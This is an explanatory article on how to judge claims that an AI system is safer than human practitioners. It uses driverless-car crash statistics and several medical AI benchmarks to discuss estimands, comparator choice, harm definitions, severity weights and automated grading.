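# Statistical standards for claiming that an AI system is safer than human practitioners

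## What it means to claim that an AI system is safer than people

To claim that an AI system is safer than people is to claim that its decisions hurt someone less often than human decisions do in the same work. For example, *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht et al., 2025) reported that the best large language models outperform generalist physicians on safety. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, states that its driving system is safer than the overall population of human drivers in the areas where it operates, measured by crashes of a given severity per vehicle mile.

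A good deal of data stands behind both sentences. Someone who has to act on them, by licensing a product or by getting into a car, needs more than the word "safer". A complete claim would run like this:

> This version of the system, at this threshold, causes fewer harms of this kind per unit of work than these people under these conditions.

Waymo's wording comes close because it specifies the people, place, kind of harm and unit. The claim "AI is safer than human drivers" leaves out almost all of these details.

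### The parts of a complete claim

A claim that an AI system is safer than people depends on which model and version was tested. Wu and colleagues tested 31 models. On their safety score, the strongest model beat a group of ten internists by 9.7 percentage points, and the same internists beat the weakest models by 19.2. Whether AI was safer than the physicians therefore depended on the model. Updates can also make a result outdated. Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* describes a test of ChatGPT Health, a consumer health tool, at one point in time, and the researchers warn that its performance may change because developers update such models often. Waymo mostly pools all its driverless miles to date, across software and hardware releases, on the ground that smaller slices would weaken the statistics. That is defensible, but the resulting claim covers the service's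 record so far, not the safety of the next release, which Waymo assesses through a separate process.

The threshold is the score at which a system switches from one action to another. For example, a triage tool might give each patient a risk score from 0 to 100 and send everyone above 20 to the emergency department. If the hospital lowers the threshold to 5, the tool will miss fewer emergencies but send in more people who aren't seriously ill. This changes the tool's harm rate, and perhaps whether it is safer than clinicians, even though the software is the same. A safety claim that doesn't specify the threshold covers every possible threshold, including those no one tested.

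The kind of harm matters just as much. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), an independent analysis by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, reports that over the same distance, Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes of the kind people normally report to the police than human drivers did, and 81% fewer crashes with injuries. Both figures cover the same cars and miles and differ only in the definition of harm.

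A safety comparison also depends on the unit of work used to calculate the rates. Waymo gives the example of two cars that each drive 100 miles and then hit each other. Together they have had one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has had one crash in 100 miles. A driverless car that drives 100 miles and then collides with somebody has the same record as each of those drivers, but an analyst who compares its rate with the pair's one crash per 200 miles will conclude that it is twice as dangerous. This mistake is easy to make because official summaries often count crashes rather than crashed vehicles. American police reports for 2022 work out to 1.9 crashes per million miles, or 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. In medicine, harm rates per decision, per patient and per year can rank the same two practitioners differently. For example, a tool with half the clinicians' harm rate per patient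 will still cause five times as much harm in total if it sees ten times as many patients.

The last element is the comparator, which consists of the people and the conditions they work under. The internists in the medical study could search the internet and consult reference works but could not use AI. Waymo's comparator is everyone who drives a passenger vehicle on the relevant local roads, including drunk and drowsy drivers. Evidence that a system is safer than the average driver is not evidence that it is safer than an alert, sober one. The conditions also include location. In the IIHS analysis, Waymo's crash rate was 76% below the human rate in Phoenix, 35% below it in San Francisco, and 4% above it in Austin, where the sample was small. *Rise of the machines*, the study behind those figures, limits its results to the driverless vehicles studied.

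### The estimand

A complete claim describes a quantity that statisticians call the estimand. In *Estimand frameworks for causal inference in clinical research and regulatory decision making*, Hernán, Stensrud and colleagues (2026) define it as "what we want to estimate". They list its components, including the population, the actions being compared and the outcome, and add that researchers must also choose the contrast, usually a ratio or a difference. They write that medical researchers have too often produced precise numbers that no one knew how to use, because the question was too vague.

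FDA's *E9(R1) Statistical Principles for Clinical Trials* (2021), the American drug regulator's edition of an international guideline, distinguishes the estimand from the estimator, which is the method of calculation, and the estimate, which is the resulting number. Under the guideline, researchers should also settle the estimand before the trial begins. Otherwise, as the crash figures above illustrate, an analyst who has already seen the data can pick whichever definition of harm gives the most flattering result, without making an arithmetical error.

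The same guideline describes an estimand as a summary of what would happen to the same patients under each of the treatments compared. The word "causes" in the complete claim about an AI system refers to this kind of comparison. If clinicians see the sickest patients and the tool sees the rest, the clinicians' patients may come to more harm even if the clinicians are safer. A fair comparison must therefore give both sides the same work or adjust convincingly for the difference.

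*Statistics in the Age of AI (2026)* uses the term "target substitution" for a common way of missing the estimand, in which an analyst replaces a hard question with one that is easier to compute but different in substance. In claims about AI and safety, the easier question is very often about accuracy.

### Four claims that sound alike

Accuracy measures how often a system gets the right answer. International Business Times UK's *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing* (October 2026) reported that a Microsoft system had diagnosed more accurately than generalist physicians in controlled simulations. That is an achievement, but it doesn't show that the system is safer, because accuracy counts all errors equally. If a doctor makes ten mistakes in a hundred diagnoses, all about minor rashes, and a tool makes five, including three missed heart attacks,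 the doctor is safer even though the tool is more accurate.

Agreement with clinicians is an even less direct measure of safety. Doctronic, a company whose AI renews prescriptions in a pilot scheme in Utah, told Fortune (2026) that its system matches human clinicians' decisions 99.2% of the time. The system and the clinicians may both be wrong when they agree, and we can't tell from the figure who was right when they disagree. The remaining 0.8% is also not obviously small, since it would amount to 8,000 disagreements in a million renewals. A critic in the same article argued more generally that even a low error rate can do real harm at scale.

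"Safer on average" is a claim about harm itself. It requires a finding of superiority, meaning that the system's harm rate is lower than the comparator's and the statistical uncertainty is small enough to rule out no difference. A system that is safer on average can still be worse for a particular group of patients or in a particular city.

Showing that an AI system is "not less safe" than people is in one respect harder than showing that it is safer, because researchers must also decide in advance how much extra harm they would still accept as "not worse". This limit is called the non-inferiority margin, and to establish non-inferiority they must show that the true excess of harm is very probably smaller. Finding no significant difference is not enough, since a study with only twenty patients, for example, will hardly ever find one even if the difference is real.

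Whether an AI system is "safe enough" is a judgement about acceptable risk. A comparison with people cannot settle it alone, because a system could be safer than a very poor comparator and still be unacceptable. Waymo presents its crash statistics as evidence of a benefit relative to human drivers. It justifies the claim that a release is safe enough separately, in a structured argument that it calls a safety case and completes before deploying the cars.

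### The statistical vocabulary

Write p<sub>H</sub> for the humans' harm rate and p<sub>A</sub> for the AI system's. There are two common ways to express the gap between them:

absolute difference = p<sub>H</sub> − p<sub>A</sub>

relative reduction = (p<sub>H</sub> − p<sub>A</sub>) / p<sub>H</sub>

Reducing harms from 2 in 100 to 1 in 100 is a 50% relative reduction, and so is reducing them from 2 in a million to 1 in a million, but the first absolute reduction is ten thousand times larger. Relative and absolute reductions can also rank results in opposite orders. Waymo reports a 95% reduction in crashes with serious injury or death (55 fewer crashes) and an 82% reduction in crashes with any injury (841 fewer). Anyone deciding whether to adopt a system will want both figures.

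The remaining terms deal with chance. Waymo explains them with a school exam example, repeated here with a slightly simpler calculation. In a school district, 30% of pupils fail a test, but in one class, 10 of the 20 pupils fail. That class may really be different, or it may only have been unlucky.

The null hypothesis is that there is no real difference, so each pupil in the class has the same 30% chance of failing as everyone else. The expected number of failures is then six. The p-value is the probability, if the null hypothesis is true, of a result at least as far from the expected number as the one observed. For ten failures, this is the probability of a result at least four away from six in either direction, which is about 0.08. In a second class of 20, only one pupil fails, and the p-value is about 0.025. By convention, researchers call a result statistically significant when its p-value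 is below 0.05, so the second class differs significantly from the district, but the first class, with a failure rate of 50%, does not.

A confidence interval gives the same information in a more useful form, as a range of values compatible with the data. For the first class, the 95% interval for the underlying failure rate runs from about 27% to 73%, which includes the district's 30% but also rates more than twice as high. For the second class, it runs from about 0.1% to 25%, which excludes 30%. When researchers compare two harm rates, they usually calculate an interval for the difference and check whether it includes zero. The "95%" means that over many repeated studies, about 95% of the intervals made this way would contain the true value.

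The false positive rate is the probability of a significant result when there is no real difference, and the 0.05 convention holds it to about one in twenty. (Doctors also use the phrase for the share of healthy people whom a test wrongly flags.) The chance that a significant result is real depends partly on how plausible the claim was beforehand, which the p-value does not measure. Suppose that researchers test 100 AI tools, of which 10 truly differ from clinicians in safety, and that each study has an 80% chance of detecting a true difference. They will get about 8 correct positive findings and, from the other 90 tools, 4 or 5 false ones, so more than a third of their significant results will be wrong. Waymo's own page therefore makes a mistake when it explains significance as being "95% confident the result is not due to chance".

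That 80% chance of detection is the study's power, the probability of a significant result if a difference of a given size exists. Power grows with the amount of data and the size of the difference. If a class's true failure rate were 50%, a test on 20 pupils would detect the departure from 30% only about 41% of the time, compared with about 98% for a test on 100 pupils. Studies of rare harms need a lot of data to reach adequate power. Waymo does not yet publish a separate comparison for deaths because, it says, its cars have not driven far enough for one to reach significance.

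### A running example

In this invented example, a hospital gives the same 1,000 triage cases to a group of clinicians and to an AI tool, and each side decides every case independently. Each decision counts as either safe or unsafe. The clinicians make an unsafe decision in 60 cases and the tool in 45. Both make an unsafe decision in 20 cases, so only the clinicians do in 40 cases and only the tool does in 25.

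| | Tool safe | Tool unsafe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Clinicians safe** | 915 | 25 | 940 |
| **Clinicians unsafe** | 40 | 20 | 60 |
| **Total** | 955 | 45 | 1,000 |

The clinicians' rate of unsafe decisions is 6.0% and the tool's is 4.5%. The raw difference is 1.5 percentage points, or a quarter of the clinicians' rate.

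## Which humans the system is compared with, and under what conditions

The clinicians in the running example made unsafe decisions in 6.0% of cases, but that is a group average. Suppose five clinicians shared the 1,000 cases equally and made 6, 8, 10, 14 and 22 unsafe decisions, giving individual rates of 3%, 4%, 5%, 7% and 11%. The tool, at 4.5%, is safer than the group average and safer than three of the clinicians, but less safe than the other two. If the tool does equally well on everyone's cases, a hospital that gives it the weakest clinician's 200 cases can expect 13 fewer unsafe decisions, or three more if it gives it the strongest clinician's cases instead.

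The weakest clinician also accounts for most of the tool's advantage. The other four have a combined rate of 4.75%, barely above the tool's.

### The choice of people

Which people belong in the comparison depends on what someone wants to know.

| Comparator | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Average practitioner | Would harm fall if the system took over work at random from the people who do it now? |
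| Specialist | Is the system safer than the person who ought to handle a difficult case? |
| Best performer | Is the system safer than any human? |
| Attentive, unimpaired practitioner | Is the system as safe as someone doing the job properly? |
| Practitioner who uses AI | Is the system safer alone than as an assistant? |
| Care otherwise available, including none | Are the system's users better off than they would have been without it? |

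The best performer is hard to identify, because luck makes some people look better than they are. If five clinicians all had a true error rate of 6% and each was tested on 200 cases, the lowest observed rate among them would be about 4% on average. The clinician with that rate could seem safer than the AI system without being so. Researchers can avoid this by picking the best performers on one set of cases and testing them on another.

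The last comparator in the table depends on who the users are. Suppose that 10% of people with some complaint come to harm if no one treats them, 2% if they see a doctor and 5% if they rely on an AI tool. If a share w of the tool's users would otherwise have gone without care, then without the tool their overall harm rate would have been

10% × w + 2% × (1 − w)

This is higher than the tool's 5% whenever w is above 37.5%. The tool therefore reduces harm in a district with no doctors and increases it in a city where people use it instead of going to a clinic. Even where it reduces harm overall, it leaves the people who would have seen a doctor worse off. In *Did AI really beat ER doctors at ER triage?* (2026), Kristen Panthagani, who is training in emergency medicine, fears that headlines about AI beating doctors will persuade some of these people to skip an expensive emergency visit.

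### Matching the conditions

How well people perform depends on what they have to work with. If the doctors in a study lack something they would have on the ward, the measured gap between them and the system combines the effect of replacing the doctor with a machine and the effect of taking that thing away from the doctor.

The right test conditions depend on the purpose of the comparison. To compare ability, researchers should give both sides the same information, time and tools. To predict results in a hospital, they should give each side what it would have there, even if that is unequal. For example, an AI system that can read a long medical record in seconds will have the same advantage in the hospital, so this second kind of test should preserve that advantage.

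Information is the hardest condition to equalise. Many medical studies give doctors and the language model the same written case, which puts only the doctors at a disadvantage because they would normally also see and hear the patient. The written case may also contain much human work, since somebody had to examine the patient, decide what mattered and write it down.

Study conditions can bias the comparison for or against the AI system. A doctor in a study has no patient at risk and may give up on a difficult case that they would have spent all evening on at the hospital. But the doctor is also free of the interruptions and fatigue of a real shift, which cause some of the harm that an AI system might prevent.

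A comparison can be biased if one side gives more possible answers than the other. *Multiple large language models versus experienced physicians in diagnosing challenging cases* (2025) compared seven models with 22 gastroenterologists, who had a median of 18.5 years' experience, on difficult cases in their own specialty, which makes it a demanding test. However, the models listed an average of 4.4 to 5.6 possible diagnoses per question, while the specialists listed 1.4. If an answer counts as correct whenever the right diagnosis is anywhere on the list, the side with the longer list has more chances to be right. Scoring only each side's top diagnosis removes this advantage, as does requiring both sides to list the same number of diagnoses.

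### Microsoft's MAI-DxO study

In Microsoft's study of its diagnostic system MAI-DxO, published in *Science* in October 2026, the system's lead over physicians varied with their access to reference materials. According to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026), the system found the expected diagnosis in 83% of 304 very hard cases. Physicians who could use textbooks and online references found it in 36%, and physicians without them in 22%, so the system led by 47 and 61 percentage points respectively. On a separate set of more typical emergency department cases, the system scored 80% and physicians 47%.

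*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the study, describes how the test on the hard cases works. The cases come from a teaching series in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Each begins with two or three sentences about a patient. The diagnostician, human or machine, can then ask questions, order tests or give a final diagnosis. A language model called the Gatekeeper has the full case file and reveals only the findings that the diagnostician requests. If the patient's real doctors never ran a requested test, the Gatekeeper has no real result to give and generates a plausible one, because an answer of "not available" would hint that the diagnostician was on the wrong track. A second model, the Judge, compares the final diagnosis with the published one and grades it from 1 to 5, with 4 and 5 counted as correct.

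MAI-DxO is a set of instructions that makes a language model play a panel of five doctors. One keeps a ranked list of possible diagnoses, one chooses tests, one argues against the leading diagnosis, one watches the cost, and one checks the quality of the work.

For that earlier version, Nori and colleagues recruited 21 physicians in the United States and Britain, 17 in primary care and four hospital generalists, with a median of 12 years' experience. The physicians used the same Gatekeeper as the AI and could take as long and order as many tests as they liked. On average they spent 11.8 minutes on a case and got 19.9% of cases right; the best physician got 41%. They were told not to use search engines or other outside sources, partly because the published cases and their answers are online. That restriction is sensible for testing what physicians know from memory, but it makes the 19.9% a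 poor estimate of how they perform at work, where they can look things up. The 36% in the published study is a better estimate of that.

Even the physicians with references worked alone, outside their specialties, on cases that the journal had chosen for their difficulty. In a hospital, a generalist with such a patient would call in a specialist. Nori and colleagues acknowledge this and ask whether a system with such broad knowledge should be compared with an individual physician or a whole hospital team. The published study does not include specialist teams. The system's 47-point lead therefore applies best to places where a generalist has no one to call, and the researchers suggest that remote and poorly resourced clinics might gain most. The lead is smaller, at 33 points, on the emergency cases, which are closer to ordinary work.

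These are large differences in accuracy, but they don't measure safety, partly because the scoring treats all wrong answers alike. Grades of 3 and 1 on the Judge's scale both count as wrong, although a 3 means that the diagnosis is in the right general category but contains a major error, and a 1 means that acting on it would probably lead to harmful care.

The hard cases also include no one who is healthy or has only a minor complaint. Nori and colleagues point out that they therefore could not measure false positives, such as diagnosing cancer in someone who doesn't have it. A system that suspected rare diseases in everybody could do very well on these cases and still send many healthy people for biopsies. The benchmark counts the dollar cost of the tests each side orders, but not the pain or risk to the patient. Microsoft plans a study at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston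 in which real patients will talk to the system and researchers will compare its assessments with physicians'.

### The o1 study and the missing emergency physicians

Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, tested o1, a language model from OpenAI, on the records of 76 randomly selected emergency patients from the same Boston hospital. They divided each record into three stages: arrival at triage, examination by an emergency physician, and admission to a ward or intensive care. At each stage, o1 and two experienced physicians read the same material and each listed up to five possible diagnoses. Two other physicians graded the lists without knowing who had written them. These graders rarely guessed who had written a list, and one answered "can't tell" 94.4% of the time. The table shows how often each list contained the correct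 diagnosis or one very close to it.

| Stage | o1 | Physician 1 | Physician 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triage | 67.1% | 55.3% | 50.0% |
| Emergency physician's examination | 72.4% | 61.8% | 52.6% |
| Admission | 81.6% | 78.9% | 69.7% |

The conditions match well in several respects. The records were real and untidy, the system and the humans saw the same text, and the five-diagnosis limit kept their lists comparable. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model* (2026), Aldo Faisal of Imperial College London called the evaluation method exemplary.

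Panthagani pointed out that the two physicians compared with o1 were specialists in internal medicine, who mostly treat patients after admission, although news reports had announced that AI had beaten emergency doctors. Emergency physicians have far more practice at forming a view from a few lines of triage notes. Panthagani also observed that o1 did slightly better than the internists at the two stages that emergency physicians normally handle, and no better at admission, the stage that internists normally handle. NPR issued a correction, and TechCrunch changed its headline.

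Brodeur and colleagues emphasise that o1's lead was widest where information was scarcest. This pattern fits Panthagani's explanation, but o1 may instead be better at diagnosing from incomplete information. The gap would then narrow as the record fills up and the diagnosis becomes easier for everyone. Only a test with emergency physicians could distinguish between the two explanations.

Two physicians are also too few to represent any specialty. At triage, o1 was right in 51 of the 76 cases and the physicians in 42 and 38. At admission, o1 was right in two more cases than the better physician, who was right in seven more than the other. Since the two physicians differed that much, a third internist might have scored above o1 or well below it. The hundreds of physicians that the paper's abstract mentions as a baseline took part in the other experiments, which used written teaching cases and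 vignettes.

Panthagani's deeper objection is that the study's task doesn't match what emergency physicians do. An emergency physician who sees a patient with chest pain wants to know first whether the patient might die. With room for only five diagnoses, the physician will list a heart attack and other deadly conditions ahead of heartburn, even if heartburn is more likely. If the patient turns out to have heartburn, the study scores the list as a failure, although the physician has done the job correctly. Panthagani argues that a better measure for triage would be how often each side misses a deadly condition.

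Brodeur and colleagues partly concede the point in the paper. They write that emergency decisions often centre on triage, immediate treatment and where to send the patient, rather than on diagnostic accuracy, and they call the experiment a proof of concept. The same caveat appears in their preprint, *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (2024), which has a bolder title than the published version. They do not discuss the choice of internists in either passage.

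The study did measure something close to what Panthagani asks for, but on teaching cases rather than emergency records. For 18 cases, it compared how many of the "cannot-miss" diagnoses the model and the physicians had listed at triage. An early version of o1 included a median of 92%, which was not significantly higher than the share for experienced or trainee physicians. With so few cases, this doesn't show that the model and the physicians performed equally, but it does mean that the model had no demonstrated advantage on the measure most relevant to safety.

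Another of the experiments is relevant to choosing between a system alone and a doctor who uses one. On five cases about how to manage a patient, the early o1 had a median score of 89%, compared with 41% for physicians using GPT-4, an older model, and 34% for physicians using conventional resources. Brodeur and colleagues took the physicians' scores from a previous study instead of testing both sides together. *Enumeration Versus Reasoning in Large Language Model AI Clinical Benchmarks* (2026), a letter in response to the paper, argues that the 55-point gap between o1 and physicians with conventional resources can't be attributed cleanly to the model's superiority. The comparison with AI-assisted physicians also goes out of date as assistants improve, and a doctor working today would have a much better one than GPT-4.

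### Average drivers and ideal drivers

Waymo compares its cars with all drivers of passenger vehicles on the local roads because it wants to measure the change from the crashes that happen there now. This comparison shows whether injuries would fall if its cars took over miles at random from local drivers, but in practice the miles aren't random. A driverless taxi may replace a sober professional driver or a customer who would otherwise have driven home drunk, and the benefit is much greater in the second case.

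Waymo's cars are fairly new, whereas the local traffic includes many old cars without automatic emergency braking, so some of the apparent benefit of replacing the driver could come from replacing the car. Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re examined this in 2024 using insurance claims. Waymo had 92% fewer bodily injury claims per mile than human-driven vehicles in general, and 90% fewer than recent human-driven models with modern safety features. The difference in vehicles therefore explains very little of the gap.

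Waymo also compares its system with a more demanding benchmark called NIEON ("non-impaired, eyes always on the conflict"), a computer model of a driver who is sober and never looks away from a developing danger. The model still takes time to react, and Waymo based its reaction times on how people respond when traffic does something surprising. Researchers can put the model and Waymo's software in the same simulated emergency and see which avoids the collision.

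In 2022 Waymo reported such a test on a small set of reconstructed fatal crashes in which another road user had created the danger. NIEON prevented 62.5% of the collisions and Waymo's system 75%. NIEON reduced the risk of serious injury by 84% and Waymo's system by 93%, counting both the collisions they prevented and those they made less severe. No human is as attentive as NIEON all the time, so this is a high standard for responding to danger. However, it leaves out how often a driver gets into danger, which is a large part of driving safely, and it depends on a model that Waymo itself built.

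Critics of the status quo comparison say the average is too low a bar because drunk, drowsy and distracted drivers drag it down, as the weakest clinician does to the group in the running example. Waymo replies that no one knows how many miles the better drivers cover. The police may record that a driver in a crash was drunk, but nobody records how many miles people drive drunk without crashing, so the crash rate for sober drivers can't be calculated.

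That reply is right about the exact rate, but crash records alone can set a limit on it. If impaired drivers account for a share c of crashes and a share m of miles, then

other drivers' crash rate / average crash rate = (1 − c) / (1 − m)

Since 1 − m can't be more than 1, the other drivers' rate must be at least 1 − c times the average, whatever the mileage. About 30% of American road deaths occur in crashes involving a drunk driver. If drunk drivers also accounted for 30% of injury crashes, sober drivers would have at least 70% of the average injury crash rate. In the IIHS analysis, Waymo's rate was 19% of the human average, so removing drunk drivers from the comparison group would shrink Waymo's advantage but not come close to eliminating it. The excluded drivers would have to account for at least 81% of injury crashes to do that. Also excluding drivers who were tired, speeding or looking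 at a phone would bring the share closer to 81%, but how close is uncertain, because the police often can't tell whether a driver was paying attention.

This argument fails for a small group of excellent drivers, because the result depends on their share of the miles driven, which we don't have. Suppose the most careful drivers account for 5% of injury crashes. If they drive 10% of the miles, their crash rate is half the average, which is much higher than Waymo's. If they drive 40%, their rate is an eighth of the average, which is lower than Waymo's.

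## What counts as harm and who judges it

In the running example, the clinicians made 60 unsafe decisions and the tool made 45, but "unsafe" could mean several things. It could mean that the patient got worse, that a panel of doctors judged that the decision could have hurt somebody, or that the decision broke a clinical guideline. The arithmetic is the same under each definition, but the result supports a different claim.

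### Observed harm, potential harm and process errors

Observed harm is an injury, death or other bad outcome that happened. Safety claims are ultimately about observed harm, so it is the best evidence for them when there is enough of it. But serious harm is often too rare for a small study to measure, and someone has to record it. Crash statistics, for example, depend on which crashes people must report. Some patients also deteriorate under good care, so a bad outcome counts against a decision only if a different decision would have prevented it.

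Potential harm is the harm that experts think could follow if someone acted on a decision. Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route*, an audit of AI decisions during hospital admissions, rate it from 0 (no foreseeable consequence) to 3 (a credible risk of death, permanent disability or similar), and call a decision potentially unsafe if it scores 2 or more. Potential harm is a surrogate outcome, meaning a measure that researchers use in place of actual harm. They can collect it quickly and without putting patients at risk. For harmful recommendations, its relation to actual harm is roughly

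actual harm rate = rate of harmful recommendations × share that someone acts on × share of those that injure the patient

The last two factors can be well below 1. Chen and colleagues cite a study of an AI system in African primary care in which 67 of 115 actively harmful recommendations, or 58%, reached the final clinical record. Similarly, when an AI assistant fails to suggest a test, nobody is harmed if the doctor orders it anyway.

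A process error is a departure from good practice, whether or not it could hurt anyone. A doctor who prescribes penicillin without asking about allergies has made one even if the patient has no allergies. Chen and colleagues rate process errors separately from harm, because an unjustified test may be unacceptable but harmless, and a defensible treatment may still carry risk. Process errors are common enough to study in small samples and help developers find faults, but a system that makes fewer of them does not necessarily injure fewer patients.

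The audit also shows how much a study can miss by judging only the final diagnosis. Chen and colleagues replayed 96 cardiology admissions at a Chinese teaching hospital to seven AI systems, revealing the evidence in the order it had become available. In 55.2% of the cases where a system reached an acceptable final diagnosis, it had made at least one potentially unsafe decision along the way. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the systems, reached an acceptable diagnosis in 91.6% of its cases, but 35.2% of those successes included a potentially unsafe decision. Nobody rated the decisions of the patients' real doctors in the same way, so these figures don't show whether the AI systems were more dangerous than the doctors.

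### Omission and commission

An error of commission is a harmful action, such as prescribing a dangerous combination of drugs. An error of omission is a failure to do something the patient needs. In Wu and colleagues' example of a simple urinary infection, the doctor should order a urine test, prescribe a standard antibiotic and explain when to come back, but should not prescribe opioids, order an advanced scan or send the patient to the emergency room.

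A system that recommends more will tend to make fewer omissions and more errors of commission. A study that counts only one kind of error can therefore favour one side because of how much it recommends. For example, a study that counts only errors of commission would record no errors for a system that recommends nothing.

The balance matters because omissions accounted for more than 80% of language models' severe errors in the current version of Wu and colleagues' study. Omitting urgent actions was also the system's most common kind of failure in Chen and colleagues' hospital cases.

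Saying more is not always safer. In an earlier version of the study, Wu and colleagues used prompts to make models more or less restrained in what they recommended. Across all the systems they tested, safety was highest at a moderate level of restraint. Less restraint improved the safety score of OpenAI's GPT-5 but lowered that of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash.

Omissions are also harder to count, since there is no limit to the things a doctor didn't do. Chen and colleagues counted an omission only if the patient needed the action at that point in the case or the system explicitly declined it. Wu and colleagues instead listed the possible actions for each case in advance.

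### How NOHARM measures harm

Their benchmark, NOHARM, began with 16,399 electronic consultations at Stanford Health Care. In each one, a primary care doctor had asked a specialist about a patient, and the specialist had answered after reading the chart. Physicians picked 149 candidates, and specialists approved the final 100 cases, ten in each of ten specialties. Wu and colleagues test whether a model is consistent by using ten variants of each case, with small changes that shouldn't affect the right answer.

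Eight language models, asked for both good and bad recommendations, generated the list of possible actions. Their 17,278 suggestions were merged into 4,249 options, about 42 per case, and physicians checked that each was plausible. Recommendations that aren't on the list aren't scored, so a doctor gets no credit for a sensible idea that all eight models missed, and a dangerous recommendation they missed carries no penalty.

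Three physicians then independently rated each option on a scale from 1 to 9, producing 12,747 ratings. Each rating reflects both whether the action is appropriate and how much harm a mistake about it could cause.

| Rating | Should the system recommend it? | Possible error | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | Yes | Omission | Severe |
| 8 | Yes | Omission | Moderate |
| 7 | Yes | Omission | Mild |
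| 4–6 | Uncertain | None | None |
| 3 | No | Commission | Mild |
| 2 | No | Commission | Moderate |
| 1 | No | Commission | Severe |

An error counts as severe only if all three raters grade it severe; otherwise it counts as moderate. This rule errs toward undercounting severe errors. If each rater independently graded 80% of the truly severe errors as severe, only 51% of them would count as severe.

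Wu and colleagues report that the experts' ratings were concordant for 95.5% of the appropriate and inappropriate options. They count three ratings as concordant if all three are within two points of each other. Ratings of 7, 8 and 9 therefore count as agreement, even though one rater thinks that omitting the action would do mild harm and another thinks the harm would be severe. The 95.5% figure shows that the experts largely agreed on what to do, but it is much weaker evidence that they agreed on how bad a mistake would be.

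Finally, each model writes a plan for the patient in its own words. An automated grader built from language models picks out the recommended actions and matches them to the list. The experts' ratings then determine which errors the model made.

The share of cases with at least one severe error ranged from 2.9% for the best model to 24.6% for the worst. (The abstract, which covers 28 models, gives a maximum of 22.6%.) A plan that only reassured the patient had a severe error in 37% of cases, so every model was safer than inaction by this measure.

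The 37% also depends on the cases. Doing nothing can cause only omissions, so a severe omission was possible in 37% of cases. In the other 63%, a model could make a severe error only by recommending something dangerous. The same model would probably make severe errors more often on more urgent cases, and Wu and colleagues warn against reading their rates as the frequency of harm in real clinics.

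### Severity weights

To combine errors of different severity into one score, researchers have to decide how many mild errors are as bad as a severe one. Wu and colleagues give mild, moderate and severe errors weights of 1, 8 and 24, but an earlier version of their study used 1, 5 and 25. With the change, a severe error counts as much as three moderate ones instead of five.

That is enough to reverse a ranking. In this invented example, a tool and a group of clinicians handle the same 100 cases. Each side's score is the weighted sum of its errors, so lower is better.

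| | Tool | Clinicians |
|---|---|---|
| Severe errors | 2 | 4 |
| Moderate errors | 14 | 6 |
| Mild errors | 20 | 20 |
| Score with weights 1, 5, 25 | 140 | 150 |
| Score with weights 1, 8, 24 | 180 | 164 |

The tool makes two fewer severe errors than the clinicians and eight more moderate ones, so it is safer only if a severe error counts for more than four moderate ones. The tool is therefore safer under the earlier weights and the clinicians are safer under the current ones, although neither has changed any decisions. How much weight to give a severe error is a value judgment that more data can't settle.

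NOHARM's actual scores are more complicated than this sum. The current main score combines two fractions:

precision = weight of the appropriate actions recommended / weight of all listed actions recommended

recall = weight of the appropriate actions recommended / weight of all appropriate actions listed

score = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Errors of commission lower precision, and omissions lower recall. Wu and colleagues also reduce the recall of very long answers, because longer answers tend to include more of the listed actions. They give a case a score of zero if the answer contains a severe error.

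The weights come from a search for values that kept the ranking of models stable. Stability is a reasonable statistical criterion, but it isn't evidence that severe harm is 24 times as bad as mild harm. The weights seem to matter little for comparing models with each other, since ranking them by severe errors alone gives nearly the same order. But doctors may make a different mix of errors than models do, so the weights could still matter when comparing the two. If a study publishes the number of errors at each level of severity, readers can apply their own weights.

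### The comparison with ten physicians

In the December 2025 version of the study, the best model led ten internists by 9.7 points (95% confidence interval 7.0 to 12.5). The internists answered only a subset of the cases. PPC Land, a marketing news site, reported that AI systems outperform generalist physicians on safety.

The 9.7-point gap is a difference in weighted scores, so it doesn't mean that the model would have harmed 9.7 fewer patients in every hundred. The confidence interval accounts for chance variation in the results, but not for the possibility that the experts' ratings or the weights were wrong. The cases also put generalists at a disadvantage. Each was included because a primary care doctor had asked a specialist for help, so the benchmark concentrates on questions that generalists find hard. In practice, the doctor who asked also got the specialist's answer.

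The current version replaces the ten internists with 101 generalists in a randomised study of AI assistance and compares them with the models on the combined score described above. Wu and colleagues still report a large gap between the best models and unaided generalists, but they add that the best physician responses, when pooled, matched the best single model. Their main conclusion about physicians is now that AI assistance improved physicians' plans, although the physicians often left out essential advice the AI had given them.

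### Automated judges

Experts are too slow and expensive to grade every answer from every new model, so researchers increasingly use a language model as the judge. They usually test it by measuring how well it agrees with physicians. The raw percentage of agreement can mislead when harm is uncommon. Two judges who each call a random 10% of decisions unsafe will agree on 82% of them by luck. A statistic called Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

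kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Kappa is 0 when the judges agree only as often as chance would predict, and 1 when they always agree. If the two judges above agreed on 90% of decisions, kappa would be (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.44.

Wu and colleagues compared their grader with three physicians on 1,410 labels and found an average kappa of 0.804. The physicians' agreement with one another was slightly lower, at 0.784. Chen and colleagues found a kappa of only 0.21 between their automated judge and a panel of physicians on which AI decisions were potentially unsafe. The judge classified 50.0% of the decisions as potentially unsafe, and the physicians classified 23.5% that way.

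These figures also imply the judge's error rates. With those two shares, chance alone would produce agreement on 50% of decisions, so a kappa of 0.21 means that the judge and the physicians agreed on about 60%. Both therefore called a decision unsafe about 17% of the time, only the judge did 33% of the time, and only the physicians did 6.5% of the time. The judge caught about 72% of the decisions that the physicians considered unsafe but also flagged about 43% of those they considered safe.

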